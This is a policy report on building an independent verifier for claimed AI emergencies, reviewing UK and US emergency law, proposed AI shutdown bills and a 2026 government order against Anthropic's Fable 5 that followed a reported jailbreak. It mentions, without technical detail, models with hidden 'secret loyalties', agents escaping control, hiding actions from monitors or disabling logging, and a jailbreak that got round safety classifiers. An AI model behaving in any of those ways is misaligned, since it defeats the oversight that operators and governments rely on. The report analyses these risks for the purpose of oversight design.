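# Designing an independent verifier for claimed AI incidents and emergencies

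## What an AI emergency verifier would check, and for whom

An AI emergency verifier would be a body that checks claims about dangerous AI incidents. It would establish whether an incident happened, what caused it and whether the danger continues, but it could not declare an emergency itself. Many countries give their leaders emergency powers that can be used only in a declared crisis and are subject to fewer of the usual checks by parliament or courts. A leader, an agency or an AI company could ask for those powers by claiming that an AI system has escaped control or attacked something. Whoever makes that claim may well hold most of the evidence for it, so there is a case for having an independent body check it.

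This report distinguishes two kinds of claim. In a rogue-AI event, an AI system acts outside what its developer and operator authorized, and they do not have it under control. An AI-attributed attack is an attack that someone says was carried out entirely or mostly by AI, whether or not a person directed it. Either claim would probably involve an AI agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools and can take many actions without a person approving each one. It would probably also involve a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

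False alarms of this kind have already happened. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a combat simulation in which an AI-enabled drone, trained to attack missile sites, attacked its operator because the operator kept interfering with its objective. Kilian (2024) describes the many stories about rogue military AI that followed, and the Air Force's retraction the next day. Nobody had asked for emergency powers, so the episode did little harm. But the claim and the retraction came from the same institution, and outsiders had little evidence beyond its word.

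### Four questions

"A rogue AI has attacked the power grid" sounds like one claim. A verifier would have to take it apart:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Did an AI system cause it?
3. Which system was it, and who was directing it?
4. Is the danger continuing?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. One night, substations belonging to a regional electricity company start switching off, and 200,000 homes lose power. A minister announces that Model X, a frontier developer's product, has escaped and is attacking the grid, and asks for authority to close the developer's data centres. As evidence, the minister can cite heavy traffic from the electricity company's network to Model X that night. In fact, the traffic came from an agent built on Model X that the company's engineers use for routine maintenance, and the agent was doing its usual work. A criminal caused the outage by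 buying an employee's password and typing the commands by hand.

The intrusion is real, but no AI system caused it, and the answer to the third question is a person. The danger continues because the password still works. Closing the data centres would not disable the password, and it would deprive engineers of a maintenance tool during a blackout. If a verifier answered only the first question, it would correctly confirm an attack, but most people would think it had confirmed the claim about a rogue model.

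If the criminal had handed the job to an agent, AI would have carried out the attack, but "rogue" would still be the wrong word because the agent would have done what the person running it wanted. The remedy would be to cut off one account or, if the criminal was running a copied model on private machines, to find the machines.

The third question is likely to be the hardest. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, notes that investigators frequently cannot tell which system was behind an incident, how somebody had modified it or where else it is running. Confidentiality terms in contracts typically stop the company that built a model and the company that deployed it from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other. (The summary collects points that won notable support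 in the room. It does not claim consensus.)

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes "secret loyalties", in which somebody trains a model to serve a person or small group while appearing to behave as intended. If such a model broke its operator's rules, it would look rogue but would in fact be obeying someone not yet identified.

### Why the claim might be a pretext

The worry that leaders invent emergencies is much older than AI. In 1952 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". Hadshar argues that AI could reduce the number of people a usurper needs. Seizing a government has normally taken the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but a small group with a large AI workforce might manage without them. The group would need much better AI than its opponents have. An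 emergency order that shuts down or takes over everyone else's models would give the group that advantage, which makes a rogue-AI event an unusually convenient pretext.

A claimant could invent an emergency outright if nobody could disprove it in time, but exaggerating a real one is probably easier. In a hypothetical scenario from Hadshar, a council of officials and company executives controls American AI development. The president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies, but the proposal is dropped after the council's own economic models forecast that blocking it would lead to collapse and to China overtaking the country. The council's AI systems are secretly favouring one of the companies, and less advanced models cannot detect the traces. The forecast concerns the economy rather than an escaped model, but the same problem would arise in verifying an AI emergency. A verifier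 that relied on the claimant's own models to analyse the evidence would not be independent in any useful sense.

A true claim can serve the purpose too. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the American power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes several emergency statutes, and AI surveillance of all network traffic begins. The crisis passes in perhaps 48 hours, but the surveillance stays. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force, so it is plausible that this one would linger. He adds that the president's own AI systems may soon determine what counts as an emergency. A verifier that confirmed the attack on the first day and then stopped checking would be accurate but of little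 use, so it needs to ask the fourth question more than once.

Jackson also suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and there is some evidence for that. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a study of 147 constitutions in democracies since 1816, concludes that such powers give leaders an incentive to foment conflict. The study concerns international conflict, so applying its result to AI is a guess. Still, a government or company could release a dangerous agent, deliberately or through self-serving carelessness, and then ask for powers to deal with it. A verifier therefore has to consider whether the claimant was directing the system.

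### Who judges the facts under existing law

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed emergency powers specific to AI, but both countries already have general statutes that a government could use.

The American one is the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under its central provision, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President may declare a national emergency, and must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it. The declaration lets the President use powers that Congress has granted in other laws. The Act does not define "national emergency". A House version of the bill would have required a finding, made by the President, that a proclamation was essential to the country's defence, safety or well-being. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), a Senate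 committee removed this wording as too broad and unclear, and did not try to define when a declaration is proper.

Some of the laws that a declaration unlocks do contain factual conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The answer to the verifier's third question could therefore determine which powers are available. A cyberattack directed by a foreign government might meet the condition, while the escape of an American company's model from an American data centre might not.

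American courts can review how a president uses emergency powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains, but it is much less certain that they will ask whether the emergency is real. The 2019 paper says a court might avoid that question by holding that the National Emergencies Act gives judges no workable standard, or that Congress meant to leave the matter to the President. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021), a law-journal note on President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall, argues that the federal courts offered no realistic way to challenge a pretext. The Supreme Court ruled against the President in a tariff case in February 2026, but ASIL, the American Society of International Law, reports the holding as one about the statute's scope, namely that the economic powers act does not authorize tariffs. Such a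 holding limits what a president can do in an emergency without settling who checks whether the emergency exists.

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is far more detailed. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to welfare includes disruption of energy, money, communications or transport, so the invented blackout would probably qualify, whoever or whatever caused it. Three conditions apply before anyone makes emergency regulations:

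- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- it is necessary to make provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it;
- the need is urgent.

The monarch makes the regulations by Order in Council, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for an Order would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them need only be "satisfied" that the conditions hold, and must attach a statement saying so. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property and banning specified activities.

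Neither statute requires an independent check of the facts, including whether the emergency exists. The British Act requires outside consultation in only one case. A minister who wants the regulations to set up a tribunal must first consult an outside council on tribunals, which then writes a report. The minister can skip this consultation if the matter is urgent.

The Act does set a timetable. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must meet within five. The regulations lapse seven days after the minister lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the minister may make new ones. A British verifier would therefore write first for members of both Houses, and would need to finish before they vote, within about a week. The American Act gives a verifier no such clear audience or deadline. The text on govinfo requires a review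 every six months, and Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, so in practice ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of each chamber. An American verifier would be writing for Congress, for judges who may prefer not to examine the claim, and for the public. In either country, foreign governments deciding whether to treat the event as an attack would also want to read the findings.

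### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can confirm a claim that is false, or it can delay the response to an emergency that is real.

The first error may leave a country worse off than having no verifier, because a doubtful claim would then have an independent body's backing in parliament and the courts. Evidence on emergencies in general suggests that the stakes are high. Lührmann and Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Countries tend to declare emergencies when things are already going badly, so the emergency may not account for the whole difference.

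The second error gives the incident time to do more damage. The Future Society points out that a faulty system running on millions of devices can do widespread harm before anyone notices, and confusion about who is in charge adds to the delay. Companies can also cause delay, because disclosing an incident brings lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, which give a developer reasons to deny a true claim. A government may also have reasons to exaggerate a weak claim.

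More checking reduces the first error and increases the second. There is reason to be wary of giving the verifier a veto. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful. Violations were more likely where the constitution required a second legislative chamber to approve the declaration. That is only a correlation, and "unlawful" there means contrary to the constitution, not factually baseless. One plausible reading is that leaders in a hurry skip steps that stand in their way. It seems safer to let an urgent response begin at once and have the verifier report before the first vote on continuing it, which the British timetable would allow. How confident the verifier must be by then presumably depends on the measure, since suspending one account for a day needs less proof than closing a data centre for a month.

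### Evidence and access

Logs are computer systems' records of their activity, including network traffic, logins and commands. In the invented blackout, the electricity company's logs would show that the commands that caused it came from an employee's account and that the maintenance agent had used a different one. Logs alone may not reveal whether a person or a model was typing. To find out, an investigator would want transcripts, each of which records one agent's run, including its actions, the results its tools returned and, where the developer kept it, the agent's written reasoning. The developer of Model X could produce the transcripts from Tuesday night, which would show routine maintenance.

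However, a developer normally has transcripts only for runs on computers it controls. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it elsewhere without leaving the developer a transcript. Compute records help because they show which chips ran which jobs, when and for whom. A large job that no customer ordered would stand out, at least on chips whose owner keeps honest records. All of this evidence is easy to edit, so a verifier would need a chain of custody, a record of who held each item and when, to show that nobody altered it.

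Investigators may also want to examine the model itself. With black-box access, they can only send it queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine the weights and internal states directly.

Black-box access is enough for many capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something, such as complete a simulated network attack. If Model X failed at a much easier version of the blackout, the minister's story would look weak. Success would show only that the model could have caused the blackout. Investigators must also test the right version, since companies use some models internally that they never release. White-box access gives investigators their best chance of finding a secret loyalty, though Hadshar warns that outsiders might struggle to detect one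 even with rigorous testing.

None of these levels includes the records of a particular night. An investigator who had the full weights of Model X but no logs could learn a lot about what the model can do, but would find almost no evidence of whether it accessed the substations on Tuesday. The electricity company's login records would be better evidence of that than any amount of testing, and they belong to neither the minister nor the developer.

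## Emergency shutdown proposals in Britain and the United States

In 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States drafted powers to switch off AI systems in a crisis. None of the drafts requires an independent body to confirm that the crisis is real before an order takes effect, though each has a stage where such a check could be added.

### Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued for new government powers in a report timed for the Labour Party's annual conference in autumn 2025. According to TIME, its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, fears that ministers would fall back on laws written 20 or 50 years ago without AI in mind. When they needed action within hours, they might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything". The report's 34 proposals include emergency powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict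 public access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. The think tank hoped the government's long-delayed AI bill would include all these measures, but the government's September 2026 AI update listed no such bill.

The legal gap may be narrower than the report suggests. A minister could probably use regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to demand records or ban a model. But the government would have to draft the regulations after the emergency began, and a company that had never rehearsed a shutdown might not manage one at short notice. The most useful proposal for a verifier would be the power to compel information, provided the verifier could use it without permission from the minister whose claim it was checking.

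Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power in 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with him on the text. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre, or AI systems running in one, on "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

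- a network or information system that the bill covers has suffered a security or operational compromise;
- the use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This is probably a stricter test than the 2004 Act's "satisfied", because it requires grounds that somebody else can examine. A minister could still easily meet it and be wrong. In the invented blackout, heavy traffic from Model X on the night of the outage might well count as reasonable grounds, although Model X had not caused it. The minister also would not have to show that the model had escaped, since the amendment covers compromises through "autonomous or non-autonomous means".

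The regulations would also make data centre operators install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These exercises would cover the shutdown but not how to check the claim that prompted it, though including a verifier would take little extra effort.

Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament the reasons and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The proposal does not require a vote or set an expiry date. The data centre could reopen only after a post-mortem, which must include measures to prevent a recurrence. This requirement would apparently apply even if the shutdown was ordered in error and no incident had occurred. A verifier's findings could go to Parliament with the seven-day report, and the verifier could take over the factual part of the post-mortem.

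The amendment would let the High Court cancel requirements and order compensation, but the right to apply would arise only when officials close premises or switch off systems themselves because they believe an operator is breaking the regulations. An operator that obeyed the original order would get no such right from the amendment, though it could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

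The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By September the bill was in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). It is unclear whether Sobel's clause was in the bill when it reached the Lords.

### The FRONTIER Act

The larger American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license private verifiers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

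Duties grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of such spending, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization".

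A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. Such incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, though the bill does not define loss of control. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Unless later regulations require more, the report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Logs and transcripts are not required. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, which would at least put copies outside the federal executive.

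The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its pay must not depend on the result. It can see all the records it reasonably needs, but the company can forbid it from copying or removing them, so it could struggle to establish a chain of custody.

The verification organization comes closer to being a verifier. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, noting anything that limited its work. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. If the organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. That referral could lead to an emergency order, but the bill does not require anyone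 to ask the organization whether an emergency declared by the Secretary is real.

To issue an order, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which is roughly a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The process has two stages. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can skip advance notice if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them.

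The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. These are real protections, but the Secretary could pick the hearing officer, and the decision might not come until day 40. No court could review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. Congress would receive each order within three days, but the public would see only final orders.

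One clause, which bears directly on pretexts, would bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a developer's work on a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Officials could not use the general emergency statutes instead. The clause would not stop a president from ordering surveillance of network traffic, and a president who gave a different reason for the restriction, such as espionage, might avoid it.

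To guard against capture, the bill requires an organization seeking a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but not of the government. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the licences, so an organization that disputed the Secretary's claim of an emergency would be contradicting the superior of the official who controls its licence. The bill offers some protection by listing the grounds for revocation, but it leaves plenty of room for judgment because one ground is that technology has made the organization's methods obsolete.

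The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the provision's targets. Rep. Obernolte's office defends the provision as preventing a patchwork of state rules. The provision covers any requirement to give outside assessors access to model weights or other technical materials, so a state could not create a second verifier with compulsory access to a developer's evidence.

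### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down any system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

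The bill sets no standard of evidence for that determination and no expiry date for the order. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases, outside structured testing, where a system hides an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. An agent that disabled a logging tool to finish a routine job faster would arguably qualify. The main limit on the power is that the order must be proportionate, but the danger does not have to be continuing.

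However, this text has the strongest evidence provisions of the three. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data that software sends back about its own operation. But this duty begins only when the order is issued. A company has 15 days to report an incident, and it may have deleted routine logs by then.

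Officials would then check, by on-site inspection or forensic review if necessary, that the company had carried out the order. They would be well placed to find out whether the incident had happened, but under the bill they would check only compliance. A small amendment could widen their task to include the incident itself and send an independent verifier in with them.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The Secretary would have to report the determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

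| | UK amendment | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be satisfied | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Standard of evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | None stated |
| Required check outside the executive before an order | None | None | None |
| Length of order | No limit; restart needs a post-mortem | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit |
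| Review | Report to Parliament within 7 days; High Court only in enforcement cases | Departmental hearing; courts after a final order | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court |
| Status, December 2026 | Debated in the Commons in June; later fate unclear | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Not passed; Lieu plans to push it again |

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Neither American bill had passed, and bills die when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and reports that Lieu plans to continue pursuing his bill. National Law Review includes both bills among the bipartisan proposals best placed to get 60 votes in the Senate, but the President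 can still veto them, and his administration has opposed binding safety rules.

The FRONTIER Act may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a state might be able to set up its own verifier after all.

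The same roundup describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with Moran among its chairs. When an AI system malfunctions or somebody compromises it, the caucus intends to assess the causes quickly and inform Congress's response. That is very nearly a verifier's job. But the caucus would do it through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, and a contact can decline to hand over the logs. (Other bills would create investigation boards with formal powers.)

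### No agreed threshold

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They also found no consensus on the best warning signs, and little independent validation of the tests and monitoring that detection depends on.

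A year later the drafts do offer thresholds, but the thresholds differ. If an agent's unintended behaviour did $300 million of economic damage, injured nobody and then stopped, the AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown, but the FRONTIER Act would not unless something far worse was impending. Under the British amendment, a shutdown would depend on whether a covered network was still compromised and whether the risk of further disruption was "large-scale".

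A verifier that announced only that "the threshold has been met" would therefore be of little use outside one country. It would be more useful for it to report separately on the damage, the cause, who was in control and whether the danger continues. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also need to make a forecast. Logs can show what an agent has done, but predicting whether a model is about to contribute to 50 deaths requires capability evaluations and judgment.

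### Acting first or checking first

The main argument for acting before a claim is checked is speed. Shaffer Shane describes a timescale of hours, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A week-long check would finish too late to help stop an attack that takes a day. An early order can also protect evidence.

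The strength of this case depends on the order. A rough rule is to act when p × D > C, where p is the probability that the claim is true, D is the damage the order would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the order. Suppose an attack would do £1 billion of damage this week (all figures are invented). If suspending one customer's agents would stop it at a cost of £5 million, the rule favours acting when the claim is more than 0.5 percent likely to be true. If the only way to stop it is to close the developer's data centres, at a cost of £400 million, the threshold is 40 percent.

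This calculation overstates the benefit of acting first. It ignores the possibility that the order targets the wrong system, which would prevent nothing even if the attack were real. In the blackout example, that would be true of any order against Model X. The calculation also omits political harms. A leader who wanted rivals' models switched off during a seizure of power might need only a few days, and a court ruling in the second month would come too late.

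Those are reasons to check the claim before giving the order, though the check need not be a full investigation. An hour might be enough to find out whether the event left any trace. The 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator would probably have failed, because there would have been no simulation records. The minister's claim about Model X would have passed, since the outage and the traffic were real. A quick check is good at catching invented events but poor at catching mistaken or exaggerated attributions, which I would guess are more common.

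### An order that lapses unless a verifier confirms it

A compromise would let the government immediately issue an order limited to named accounts, customers or model versions. The order would lapse after seven days, roughly the British timetable, unless a verifier confirmed that the event happened, that the named system took part and that the danger continues. The claimant, the developer and the victim would all have to preserve evidence from the first hour. The legislature could still vote to extend the order, so the verifier would not hold a veto.

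The FRONTIER Act already has part of this design, because its provisional orders lapse without a further finding. But the Secretary who issued the order also makes that finding, so the finding is not independent.

The design works fairly well in the blackout. The verifier uses the electricity company's login records to clear Model X, and the order against it ends. But the engineers may have spent several days without their maintenance agent, so the order should end as soon as the verifier rejects the claim rather than on day seven.

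A real rogue-AI event with an uncooperative developer is a harder case. The developer holds the transcripts and wants the order lifted, so a strict deadline gives it a reason to stall. One remedy is to pause the deadline when the developer withholds evidence, but not when the government does. If a third party such as the electricity company is slow, a single short extension seems fair.

If the attacker is running copied weights on private machines, the verifier might confirm that an AI system carried out the attack but find that the developer's own service was not involved. The order against the developer should then lapse, even though the attack was real and may be continuing. The verifier would need to explain this carefully, or the public would think it had dismissed the threat.

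Deliberate abuse is the hardest problem to guard against. A government could issue a new order every week, so the law would need something like the FRONTIER Act's rule that a repeated provisional order must rest on materially different facts. Even one week may be long enough for a usurper to seize power, so orders covering one or more whole developers should also have to pass the quick prior check. Giving the verifier's findings legal force has a drawback too, because a government gains more by capturing a body that can keep its orders in force than one that only gives advice.

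Seven days may be too short. The FRONTIER Act gives a verification organization that already knows the company seven days to submit a supplementary report after reaching its conclusion. A verifier starting from scratch would often have only a provisional finding by then, meaning a conclusion published before the investigation ends, with its confidence and gaps stated. Legislators would have to specify how much confidence is enough. "More likely than not" might be enough to keep one customer's agents suspended for another week. If the law required certainty by day seven, nearly every order would lapse, including those issued in response to real attacks.

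## The June 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the danger that prompted the order, either before or after it was issued.

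### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

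Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards that would unblock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Reuters reported that the government had approved the release, but its only source was an unnamed person close to the company.

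Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Fortune's sources (2026).

Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" without giving details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5. A verifier called in when Bessent first heard about the jailbreak would have had about a day to work before the order.

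### The danger the government described

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not publish his letter to Anthropic, and the journalists who saw it described it differently. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times (2026), said that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in a report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said that Lutnick had noted a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere deploying the models. Both accounts may be right, because Lutnick seems to have named a kind of misuse that the law covers without giving facts to show it was likely.

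Other officials were more specific, but they disagreed about what would end the danger:

- An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.
- David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, as Tom's Hardware reported.
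- White House officials told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could get round the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could meet this condition, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Before testing anything, a verifier would have had to get the government to write down which danger it meant. A verifier could test a patch to Fable 5, but if the real problem was weak government networks, the patch would not solve it and investigators would need to examine the networks instead. No test could satisfy the condition reported by WIRED, because failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

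Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but it argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

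Sacks thought the jailbreak was much more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei did refuse to withdraw it, but it is harder to tell from public accounts whether he also refused to fix the problem.

There were reasons to suspect a pretext, but the public evidence does not settle the government's motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar restrictions on comparable models. On the other hand, Amazon had found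 a real bypass. Two weeks later, the White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations, although it did so by request.

### The legal power and the challenges to it

Lutnick used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The controls can apply even inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*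 calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

The government did not need to declare an emergency to impose these restrictions, so a verifier that could start work only after such a declaration would never have examined the case. The FRONTIER Act's ban on bypassing its own procedure might not have helped either, since Lutnick cited military intelligence use rather than imminent catastrophe. It would be safer to let the verifier start work whenever a government restricts a model because of a claimed danger, whatever statute it uses.

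Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends it a question. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. He considers the legal theory plausible for the weights, and perhaps for dangerous answers, which might contain information needed to develop or use a controlled cyberweapon. But the case for banning all foreign use would depend partly on whether Anthropic's filters could stop those answers, which a verifier could have tested.

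On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sponsors of the two American shutdown bills. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also requested the factual basis for the claimed risk, the technical evaluations, the names of the bodies that took part in those evaluations, and the criteria for lifting the order. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. A verifier would have needed nearly all of this information.

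Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is also part of the Commerce Department.

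Kessler called the government's assessments independent. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order. Kessler's reported answers also do not make clear whether CAISI examined Amazon's jailbreak before the letter was sent.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that it had a contractual right to the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the order a week later,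 so there was little left to enjoin. A court could have accepted Legion's statutory argument without deciding whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

### Why the order ended

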